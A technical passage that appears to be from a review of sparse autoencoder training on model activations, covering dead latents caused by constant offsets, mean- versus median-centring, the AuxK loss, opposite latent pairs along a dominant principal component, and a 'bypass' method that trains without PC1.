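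At γ = 40, the SAE did not recover in 2 million training steps (about 8 billion samples). Its mean maximum cosine similarity to the planted features was 0.38. A hundred random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the trained dictionary was barely better than an untrained one. When Simon and colleagues centred the data, almost no latents died, the similarity rose to 0.97 and the reconstruction error fell by a factor of ten.

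Centring does not change the planted features or their coefficients, so the offset alone causes the difference. A γ of 40 is extreme compared with about 15 in AlphaFold3. The experiment therefore shows that an offset can ruin recovery, but not how much it reduces recovery at typical values.

Centring helped across a wide range of learning rates. In a larger test at the same γ, with 8,192 latents and k = 64, Simon and colleagues varied the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. Without centring, more than 84% of latents were dead at every rate except the highest. With centring, fewer than 6% were dead and the similarity was at least 0.98 at every rate.

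### How dead latents revive

The bias b_dec can learn the offset during training, and at low γ this fixes the problem within a few hundred thousand steps. At a γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The two kinds of dead latents recover in different ways, and only one kind recovers quickly.

Latents that are dead because TopK does not select them revive when the latents ranked above them weaken. At first, the latents best aligned with μ fire on every sample, and training uses them to reconstruct the offset. Their decoder directions have length 1, so their values must grow until they add up to roughly ‖μ‖. Once they fully reconstruct the offset, their values fall, which lowers the threshold for the top k and lets other latents in. At γ = 20 this took about 200,000 steps. Recovery was just as fast when Simon and colleagues froze the bias, so it does not depend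 on the bias.

Latents that are dead by ReLU can revive only if the decoder bias b_dec moves. Their pre-activation is wᵢ·(x − b_dec), and wᵢ receives no gradient, so b_dec is the only parameter that can change. With b_dec frozen, every latent that started out dead by ReLU stayed dead.

The bias has to learn nearly all of the offset before this helps. If it has learned a fraction β, the remaining shift is (1 − β)wᵢ·μ, and latents that have not changed since the start behave as if γ were (1 − β)γ. At γ = 20, the bias reached about 90% of the mean after 2 million steps. The effective γ is then 2, and 1.7% of random latents are dead by ReLU, compared with 42% at the start. At γ of 30 or more, the bias reached only 50–70% of the mean. If it reached 60% at γ = 30, the effective γ would be 12, and the share dead by ReLU would fall only from 44% to 36%.

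Simon and colleagues identify two reasons why the bias is so slow. One is the size of the offset. Changing an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the input it multiplies, while changing the bias has the same effect whatever the input. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ a bias needs about 1.25 million steps to move by 125. An encoder weight that multiplies an input of 125 can change the pre-activation by 0.0125 in a single step.

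They tested this with an optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. Latents captured the mean within a few thousand steps, regardless of its length. The bias reached about 60% of a mean of length 10 after a million steps, and barely moved when the mean had length 200.

The bias also learns slowly because the latents remove the error that would otherwise train it. Once they reconstruct the offset, which takes about 100,000 steps, little of it remains in the reconstruction error, and the gradient on the bias loses its consistent direction. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents at γ = 20, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

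Recovery therefore depends on the absolute length of the offset, whereas the initial death rate depends only on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and the sparse autoencoders trained on them both started with about 98% dead latents, as the TopK formula predicts. AlphaFold3's mean vector is 160 times as long as the ESM3 layer's. After the same amount of training, 98% of the latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

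Rescaling the activations should shorten the distance the bias has to travel, but multiplying every token by the same factor does not change γ. Simon and colleagues tried LayerNorm on layer 24 of ESM3, scaling every token to a length of √d. This cut the share of dead latents after training to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained on the raw activations.

### What the auxiliary loss fixes

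The standard remedy for dead latents is AuxK, an additional loss that Gao and colleagues introduced. It takes the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, e = x − x̂, and asks the dead latents to reconstruct that:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the output of the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Typically, k_aux is 512 and α is 1/32. Gao and colleagues treat a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. The extra loss gives dead latents a gradient they would otherwise lack, and adds about 10% to the computation.

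However, AuxK still applies a ReLU before computing ê, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient from the extra loss. AuxK therefore cannot directly revive latents that are dead by ReLU. It also does not help the bias learn the mean faster. Simon and colleagues compared runs with and without AuxK at five values of γ from 8 to 50, and the bias learned at nearly the same speed in both.

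AuxK helps by preventing further deaths. When the strongest latents shrink and the top-k threshold falls, some latents drop below zero and become dead by ReLU. At γ = 14, the share dead by TopK fell by 52 percentage points during this phase, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 15. At γ = 30, the TopK share fell by 32 points and the ReLU share rose by 31, so the total barely changed. Similarly, in a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the TopK share fell by 79 points and the ReLU share rose by 76. Up to about γ = 20, AuxK prevented nearly all of these new deaths by keeping the affected latents above zero. At γ = 30, it no longer made a difference.

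This account fits less well with the default set-up at γ = 40, where after about 800,000 steps AuxK had reduced the number of dead latents to roughly the level that centring achieved. In the larger test at the same γ, AuxK left more than 84% of latents dead at all but the highest learning rate. The benefit of AuxK at high γ therefore depends on the SAE's size and training settings as well as on γ.

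### Starting the bias at the centre

Mean-centring avoids the slow recovery. One can subtract μ from every activation before training or, equivalently, initialise b_dec to μ. The pre-activation is then wᵢ·(x − μ), so the shift is zero and the offset causes no dead latents. Initialising the bias to μ adds no computation when the SAE runs, because the SAE already includes that bias.

The choice of centre matters when a few very long activation vectors distort the arithmetic mean, because subtracting that mean gives ordinary tokens a new offset. Simon and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric median in the four models where the two differ most. The table shows the share of latents that were dead before training in one layer of each model, with 8,192 latents and k = 64.

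| Model and layer | Not centred | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, centring on the arithmetic mean was worse than not centring. The geometric median worked in all four, and a sample of 500 tokens was enough to estimate it. In the other 15 models, the choice made no difference.

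The same problem may affect Qwen-2.5-7B, which this comparison does not include. By the previous section's estimate, subtracting the arithmetic mean from that model's activations would leave ordinary tokens with an offset about four times as long as their own standard deviation vector. Under the TopK formula, about 91% of latents would start dead at γ = 4. This figure is extrapolated from two separate sets of measurements. Rescaling each token to the same length before centring would make the offset much smaller.

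Researchers differ on centring. Gao and colleagues start the bias at the geometric median. They note that its learning rate should in theory grow with the size of the activations, but that a very wide range of values worked in practice. This is unsurprising, since they rescale every activation to unit length and the bias starts close to where it needs to be. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes SAEs that do not centre their inputs and start with all biases at zero. Fewer than 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training, so centring is evidently not necessary for every language model.

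The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes another solution. The decoder bias still starts at zero, but each latent gets its own encoder bias, chosen from a sample of data so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. A latent that the offset shifts very negative gets a positive bias to match, which cancels the offset's effect on the encoder. The team considers this initialization important for avoiding dead latents, but had not tested every design choice separately. Since the decoder bias still has to learn the mean, latents presumably reconstruct it early in training.

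Subtracting a bias can also create a constant input where there was none. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) examined a large group of latents that almost never fired in SAEs trained on the neurons of a small transformer. Many of these neurons are only weakly active across the dataset, so subtracting the bias gave the encoder a steady non-zero value for each of them. Latents that had found no useful direction put nearly all their encoder weight on these weakly active neurons, whose steady input acted as an extra negative bias and helped keep the latents off. The team attributed the latents' failure to the L1 penalty, and only the direction of their encoder vectors to the subtraction.

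### The offset in real models

Across the 454 combinations of model and layer in the survey, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with no fitted parameters. Simon and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by ReLU.

The most detailed test of whether centring improves what an SAE learns used layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8. About 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. To measure quality, Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot and counted how many had at least one latent that predicted them with an F1 above 0.7. The smallest centred SAE captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. SAEs of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents captured 100, 121 and 127 concepts with centring, and 61, 69 and 73 without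 it.

Much of this gain probably comes from having more live latents. In a related test with 8,192 latents, only about 1,400 were alive without centring, fewer than the 2,048 in the smallest centred SAE. That test used k = 64 and the concept counts used k = 16, so the number of live latents may not be exactly the same.

Simon and colleagues also scored each latent by how similar the inputs that most strongly activate it are to one another. On ESM3, centring doubled the number of latents scoring above 0.5 but more than tripled the number scoring above zero, so the doubling is weak evidence that a typical live latent became better. The synthetic experiment, where the correct directions are known, is much stronger evidence that centring improves recovery.

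Bird-MAE, a transformer trained on birdsong, provides an independent case. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the latents in a TopK SAE were dead from the start. The cause was one of the 1,024 dimensions, which ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 across 300,000 activation vectors while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. Any distribution of values within that range has a γ above 3, which is enough for the TopK formula to predict that most latents start dead.

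The group fixed the problem by recording activations after the model's LayerNorm, which multiplies that dimension by a learned weight close to zero. Rescaling each token without this weight would leave the dimension dominant.

### Where the explanation stops

The offset matters much less for the language models in the study than for the protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. At the start of training, 33% of latents were dead in the last GPT-2 layer they measured, 10% in one layer of Pythia-410M and 67.5% in one layer of ModernBERT. Centring prevented all of these initial deaths, but training could also revive the latents. Since the survey leaves out Llama, Qwen and Gemma, it remains open whether the offset causes lasting harm in those models.

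The formulas also assume Gaussian signals, and some layers have heavier tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian, so some latents that the formula counts as dead fire occasionally. Setting C = 8 in the formula at γ = 10 lowers the predicted share of latents dead by ReLU from 34% to 21%. The measured gap was 5–15% in the affected ESM3 layers and in layers of the related model ESM2-650M. The ReLU formula is therefore closer to an upper bound. But heavy tails may improve the death rate more than they improve the SAE, because a latent that fires on one extreme token in 100,000 counts as alive but isn't much use.

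Latents can also die for reasons unrelated to the offset. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents in a 2-million-latent GPT-2 SAE died without countermeasures, even though GPT-2 has a low γ and their bias normally starts at the geometric median. Using AuxK and starting each encoder vector parallel to its decoder direction prevented most of these deaths, and only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, on GPT-4. Sparsity penalties can kill latents too. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Simon and colleagues started a centred ReLU SAE with no dead latents, and a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its latents during training.

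Centring removes only the constant part of the activations, so massive activations and position signals remain because they vary between tokens. In the DNA model Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training after centring, because a few directions hold almost all the variance. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025) links dead latents in SAEs trained on attention outputs to a similar concentration of variance.

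## A single dominant direction: opposite pairs and non-unique reconstructions

Centring removes the offset, but in many language models most of the remaining variance lies along one direction, PC1, because a few tokens have massive activations. On its own, such a signal is

x = a·v

where v is a unit vector and a is a number that changes from token to token. A single direction ought to be easy to learn. Yet SAEs often use dozens of latents to reconstruct it, and a different set in every training run.

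### Why one direction can take two latents

Latent values are never negative, so when the bias is zero, a latent pointing along v can reconstruct only the positive values of a. The negative values need a second latent pointing along −v. The two latents then have the values max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0), so they never fire together. If a is positive as often as it is negative, each fires on half the tokens.

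The bias allows another solution. If b_dec is set to the lowest value of a, the remaining signal is never negative, and one latent can reconstruct it by firing on nearly every token. Both solutions are exact and use about one active latent per token, so L0 doesn't distinguish them, but their latent values differ in size. If a is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 and its lowest value in the data is −8, the pair's total activation averages 1.6 and the single latent's averages 8, so an L1 penalty favours the pair.

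More generally, if the bias is b·v, an exact reconstruction needs a total activation of |a − b| on each token. The average of |a − b| is smallest when b is the median of a. At most half the tokens lie above the median and at most half below it, so neither latent fires on more than half the tokens. If more than half the tokens share the lowest value, that value is the median, so no tokens lie below it and one latent is enough.

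Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves a version of this that allows for reconstruction error. The loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the latent values, and decoder directions have length 1. For data on a line, some optimal solution always uses at most two latents, which point in opposite directions. This holds even if a few tokens form a cluster of extreme values, so reaching the optimum doesn't require a separate latent for them.

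When λ is small, whether the SAE uses one latent or two depends on q, the fraction of tokens at the signal's lowest value. Suppose the SAE has one latent, which is inactive on those tokens. The penalty shrinks each of its active values by λ, so the reconstruction is too low by λ on all the other tokens. The best bias makes the average error zero, so the reconstruction is too high by λ(1 − q)/q on the tokens at the minimum. A second latent could correct this error, but it lowers the total loss only if the error is larger than λ, which happens when q is below ½. The SAE therefore uses one latent for a signal that is at its minimum on more than half the tokens, and an opposite pair for a denser signal.

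Simulations agreed with both predictions. When Dorrell made ten latents available for a one-dimensional signal, only two became active, and their values matched the formula. In theory, more latents could have represented the signal together without increasing the loss, provided that each pointed along v or −v.

Opposite pairs exist only because latent values cannot be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE that keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. According to Dorrell, the dense pairs disappear in SAEs of this kind. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an ordinary SAE needed 2n latents to represent n pairs of opposite planted features, while an SAE with signed values needed n. The two features in each pair never occurred together.

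Those toy data had two separate features on each line, so an opposite pair of latents does not prove that the activations contain a dense signal. The latents' firing rates are better evidence. If the signal is dense, one latent or the other should fire on most tokens, whereas with two rare features, most tokens would activate neither.

### Opposite pairs in trained SAEs

Sun and colleagues measure how close latent i comes to having an opposite partner with an antipodality score:

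sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector and dᵢ its decoder direction. If another latent's encoder and decoder vectors are nearly opposite to these, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. A latent with a near-copy would also score close to 1, but the highest scores occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, the score increased with firing frequency, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in another layer of Gemma and in TopK SAEs trained on Gemma and GPT-2. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token, as expected if one represents the positive values of a single signal and the other the negative values.

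Dense latents in these SAEs fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which Dorrell takes as support for the theory's upper limit of one half. The match is suggestive, but the proof assumes an L1 penalty. Neither TopK nor JumpReLU penalizes the size of a latent's value, so nothing pushes the bias in these SAEs to the median. A simpler explanation for the pairs is that the bias sits somewhere in the middle of the data, which leaves values of both signs to reconstruct.

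One pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B reconstructs most of PC1, and each latent in the pair has an absolute cosine similarity of more than 0.75 with PC1. When Sun and colleagues varied L0 and dictionary size, the PC1-aligned latents remained and not many more appeared. The other dense latents have only small projections onto PC1, or even onto the span of the top five components. Gemma therefore looks much as the one-dimensional theory predicts, but models with a more dominant PC1 do not.

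### Why TopK does not determine the answer

TopK limits how many latents fire and ignores how large their values are. Let u be any unit vector perpendicular to v, and take two latents at 60° to v that lean in opposite directions:

d₁ = ½v + 0.87u

d₂ = ½v − 0.87u

If both latents have the value a, their components perpendicular to v cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. The total activation is 2a, whereas a single latent along v would need only a. When k is at least 2, the TopK loss is zero in both cases.

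Both u and the angle can be chosen freely. If two training runs end up with perpendicular u, every latent in one run has a cosine of 0.25 with every latent in the other, below the 0.7 needed to count as shared. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct a rank-one signal exactly. The active decoder directions of two such SAEs can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular.

An L1 penalty removes this freedom. By the triangle inequality, the latent values must add up to at least ‖x‖, and they reach that minimum only if every active latent points along x. For two latents at an angle θ to v, the total is |a|/cos θ, so the penalty falls as they turn towards v.

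The example also shows why removing one such latent can increase the error so much. Without d₁, the output is a·d₂, which contains half of the signal along v and an unwanted component of length 0.87a along u. The squared error is a²/4 + 3a²/4 = a², the same as if both latents were removed. At an angle of 80°, removing one latent gives a squared error of 8.3a², over eight times the error from removing both. A latent can therefore look very important because it cancels part of another latent.

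### What happens in language models

Delisle and Tan tested this with TopK SAEs at k = 64 on the middle layers of ten language models, using two to five random seeds per model. They measured each latent's importance by how much the language model's cross-entropy rose when they set that latent to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents picked at random. Across the models, fewer of the top 50 recurred when PC1 held more variance, with a correlation of −0.93.

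The missing matches are mostly latents that point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan define a latent's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate for the dictionary. Latents with intermediate alignment, in a range that starts at 0.01 or 0.03, recur at most 2.6% of the time. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles because together they cover PC1. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents.

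A few latents have an alignment with PC1 of 0.6 or more, and these recur in every run. Four of the ten models have one such latent, Gemma-2-2B has two, and the other five have none. Geometry partly explains why they recur. If the parts of two latents perpendicular to PC1 are unrelated, the cosine between the latents comes only from PC1. That cosine is just 0.05 when both alignments are 0.05, but it is high enough to count as a match when both are above 0.7.

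Massive activations use up nearly the whole sparsity budget. On tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least 0.01 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Halving k to 32 in GPT-2 cut the typical number of tiles from 65 to 35, while doubling the dictionary size did not change the number.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive such a reconstruction is to one missing latent. The spike in GPT-2 is about 47 times as long as the typical remainder of the activation. Suppose 63 latents reconstruct the spike in equal parts, each with an alignment of 0.05. Each latent then also adds a component perpendicular to the spike that is about three times as long as the remainder. The other 62 latents normally cancel this component, but if one latent is missing, the resulting error is larger than everything else the activation represents on that token.

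Delisle and Tan checked for cancellation by removing only part of each latent's contribution. For the top 50 latents in GPT-2, removing the part orthogonal to PC1 caused 97.5% of the damage, and removing the part along PC1 caused about 1%. This is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary latent has almost no PC1 part, and the figures for Gemma are just as high. A more direct measure of cancellation divides the summed squared lengths of the orthogonal parts by the squared length of their sum. This ratio is about 1 for random sets of latents, 1.9 for the PC1-aligned latents of Gemma-2-9B and 457 for those of Qwen-2.5-7B.

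Removing several latents at once gives the clearest confirmation. When the top 50 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B are removed one at a time, the increases in cross-entropy add up to 5.5. The total is 5.1 when only their sideways parts are removed, and 0.3 when only their PC1 parts are. Removing only the PC1 parts of all 50 at once raises cross-entropy by 4.4, while removing only the sideways parts raises it by 2.0. As in the two-latent example, removing one latent mainly breaks the cancellation, while removing all of them mainly loses the signal.

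These results appear to conflict with those of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, because the two studies mostly describe different parts of the dictionary. Across many seeds, models and SAE designs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that reproducible latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect. Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over all latents, from 0.11 to 0.19. The relationship reverses only at the top of the importance ranking. In GPT-2, sharing is 5.5% for the top 50 latents but 46% for the top 150, about the same as for the whole dictionary.

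Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents lie in lower-rank subspaces that do recur between runs. If so, two SAEs may represent the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. PC1 is an extreme case, because the shared region is a line and the rest of each latent's direction is largely arbitrary.

Top-50 sharing also depends on how the ranking is made. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position of each text from the ranking, sharing in GPT-2 rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Replacing a latent's non-zero values with other non-zero values, instead of setting them to zero, raised it to 83%. The same replacement gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Much of the effect in GPT-2 therefore comes from one extreme token per text and from using zero as the replacement, but these two factors do not explain the results in the other models.

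### Adding a penalty on latent values

If the ambiguity arises because the TopK loss does not penalize the size of latent values, a small L1 penalty should resolve it. Delisle and Tan added β times the sum of the latent values to the TopK loss and trained five SAEs on GPT-2 at each setting.

| β | Top-50 sharing | L0 | Content FVU | Latents with alignment from 0.01 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 65 |
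| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 461 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 1,307 |

With the penalty, sharing rose from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This strongly supports the idea that many solutions had been equally good. But the penalty did not produce the one or two latents along PC1 that the theory of an isolated direction predicts. The number of partly aligned latents grew twentyfold, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred in other runs, compared with 3% before. On real activations, the penalty seems to select one reproducible way of dividing PC1 among many latents.

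The penalty strength β has to be chosen carefully. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds and slightly different training settings, β = 0.3 left only 53 latents alive, and the SAE reconstructed almost nothing outside PC1. A high sharing rate shows that different runs agree, but they can agree on the wrong directions. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 raised sharing from 10% to 94% with no drawback, whereas β = 10 gave 98% sharing but left more than half of the content variance unexplained.

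Results from other SAE designs fit the same explanation. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had top-50 sharing of 95% to 100% in all eight models. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no such penalty, had 9.5% to 33% in the models most affected. A Gated SAE uses separate parameters to decide whether a latent fires and how strongly, and its penalty does not act on the parameters that set only the strength. In GPT-2, its top-50 sharing was 11%. Adding a penalty that acted only on those parameters raised sharing to 89%, while adding one that acted only on the encoder weights used for both decisions left it nearly unchanged at 10%.

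Delisle and Tan also kept the plain TopK loss but started one latent along PC1. The typical number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and top-50 sharing rose to 68%. Training therefore keeps the simple solution when it starts there, but rarely finds it from a random start. But content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, perhaps because the number of live latents also fell by about a quarter.

### How a good score can hide lost content

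A dominant direction also distorts the total FVU, which averages the error along PC1 and the content FVU with weights w₁, PC1's share of the variance, and 1 − w₁. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the PC1 term gives

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

They call the right-hand side the dominance factor. It predicted the measured ratio to within 0.2% in every model they checked.

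For GPT-2, w₁ is 0.9685 on the test data, which gives a factor of about 32. The SAE's total FVU is 0.0044, so it explains 99.56% of the variance, but its content FVU is 0.14. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the content. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would explain 96.85% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.89% in Qwen. In Qwen, almost the whole range from reconstructing none of the content to reconstructing all of it therefore lies between 99.89% and 100% of variance explained.

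The SAEs did learn a good deal of content. Replacing the SAE with 64 further principal components would leave 54% of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 59% in Qwen. Massive activations still affect content FVU, however. In Qwen, tokens with very long vectors are only 1.9% of the total, but the reported errors imply that they account for about a quarter of the content error.

Released SAEs vary widely on this measure, largely because their developers prepare the activations differently. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, but 1.02 to 1.05 in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For one of OpenAI's SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations it takes as input and 10.9 on the original ones.

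The ratio also depends on which tokens are tested. Qwen Scope's developers left extremely long vectors out of training. When Delisle and Tan also left them out of the test, the ratio was about 1.03 in early and middle layers. With them included, it was between 92 and 220, partly because the SAEs reconstruct those tokens very badly. In one early layer, the error outside PC1 was 178 times the content variance.

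### Training without PC1

Since PC1 is a single known direction, the SAE does not have to learn it. Delisle and Tan use a method they call bypass:

1. Subtract the mean from the training activations and compute PC1.
2. Subtract each token's PC1 component, (v·x)v, and train the SAE on what remains.
3. When using the SAE, add the PC1 component and the mean back to its output.

The language model still receives the signal required for attention sinks. The only addition is one number per token, the PC1 coefficient, which comes directly from the activation.

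| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 99.5% | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73% | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6% | 92% | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87% | 93.5% | 0.208 | 0.206 |
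| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92% | 94.5% | 0.217 | 0.215 |

The most important latents became much more reproducible, but reconstruction improved substantially only in Qwen, where content FVU fell by 34%, compared with 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The damage from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions fell by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the others. The extra coefficient explains only part of the gain, because with k reduced to 63 to compensate, the SAEs kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in the three other models tested.

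Qwen may gain so much because of how Delisle and Tan centre the data. They subtract the arithmetic mean, which leaves ordinary tokens in Qwen with a large constant offset along PC1. Their error figures imply that the offset has a length of nearly 300, concentrated in a few dimensions. At their learning rate, each entry of the bias can move by only about 6 during training, so latents have to reconstruct the offset. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's standard SAE uses about 27 of its 64 active latents on directions with an alignment of at least 0.01, compared with about three in GPT-2. Bypass removes the offset along with the spikes. If this explanation is right, centring on the geometric median would bring some of the same benefit.

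An existing SAE can be used without retraining if every latent with an alignment of 0.01 or more is left out of the importance ranking. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents. The top 50 remaining latents have a sharing rate of 77.5% to 96%, about as high as with bypass. In GPT-2, their average effect on cross-entropy is 0.013, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50, so most of the original set's apparent importance came from the tiles.

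Latents chosen from the corrected rankings can also be more useful. Delisle and Tan took five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and edited their values to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" after a sentence's subject. Latents from the standard ranking never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Latents from the bypass ranking worked 7% of the time in GPT-2, 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, latents from every ranking worked 64% to 65% of the time.

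Bypass makes little difference to the rest of the dictionary. The sharing rate over all latents stayed between 44% and 68%, and in GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. Simple classifiers used 20 latents to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, and their average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Automatic explanations of the top latents became more accurate in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. If most sparse features behave like the rest of the dictionary, a dominant direction does limited harm to their recovery, except in cases like Qwen. But none of these experiments had planted features, so they cannot measure how many correct directions the SAEs found.

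Bypass also has little to improve where PC1 is weak. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and the top 50 latents have a sharing rate of 96% without bypass and 92% with it. Even a dominant PC1 does not guarantee that bypass will help. In DINOv2, where PC1 is about as dominant as in GPT-2, bypass reduced content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333 and lowered the sharing rate over all latents from 29% to 17%.

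In the language models, one direction seems to cause most of the instability among the top latents. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan removed different numbers of principal components before training. Top-50 sharing was 4% with none removed and 86% with one removed. Removing two to 50 components gave 74% to 90%, with no consistent improvement.

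## A dense subspace of several dimensions alongside sparse features

Some dense signals span more than one dimension. Position, for example, is present on every token and spans about 9 to 13 dimensions in the models Song and Zhong examined. When the dense part of a generator has rank two or more, its individual axes may be impossible to recover even in principle, and exact reconstruction uses more active latents as the rank grows.

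### Why the individual axes cannot be recovered

Take the generator's low-rank term Vc, whose axes are the r columns of V, and suppose that the coefficients in c are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s. For any r × r rotation matrix R,

Vc = (VR)(Rᵀc)

The rotated coefficients Rᵀc have the same distribution as c. A generator with the columns of VR as its axes would therefore produce data with the same distribution, and no algorithm could tell the two generators apart from their data. The data determine the span of V and s, but not the axes.

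Sparse features don't have this problem because their coefficients are not Gaussian. When only one planted feature is active, the sample lies exactly along that feature, and a rotated dictionary would need several latents to describe it. A position signal is an intermediate case. It traces a curve with a definite shape, so rotating it within its subspace would change the data, but no axis of that subspace is special.

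Because of this ambiguity, the sharing rate falls as the subspace gains dimensions. Suppose each training run represents the subspace with opposite pairs of latents along r perpendicular axes, and the axes are rotated at random from run to run. In two dimensions, every latent has a match in the other run with a cosine of at least 0.707, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. In three dimensions about 90% of latents have a match, and in 24 dimensions only about 0.2% do. All of these SAEs recover the span perfectly, so a low sharing rate does not mean that they missed the subspace.

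### A synthetic model with a low-rank block

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related case with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each sample is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, each with a coefficient of 1. They trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. Latents matched to the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time and pointed in almost exactly the same directions as those features. Latents matched to the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and aligned poorly with those features. Other choices of rank and sparsity produced the same pattern.

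Each of the 20 features in the plane is active on 8% of samples, the same rate as each of the other 80, so the experiment tests the effect of low rank rather than density. At least one of the 20 is active on 84% of samples, but their sum takes a limited set of values, unlike a Gaussian signal.

Because of this, the 20 features are identifiable from the data, even though the SAEs failed to find them. About a third of samples contain exactly one feature from the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took samples on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the SAE's reconstruction, and added that latent's decoder direction back. If the SAE has the other features right, the resulting vector is close to one of the 20 planted features. Clustering these vectors gave directions that matched the planted features much better than the original latents did. The method needs to know how many features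 to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve reconstruction. The method would find no clusters on a Gaussian subspace.

Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 25%. If the matching threshold was 0.7, as elsewhere in the study, three latents spread evenly around the plane would match about three quarters of the directions in it, so many of the unstable latents must point partly out of the plane. The learned subspaces were clearly more similar between runs than chance would predict, but this doesn't show that the runs recovered the span exactly.

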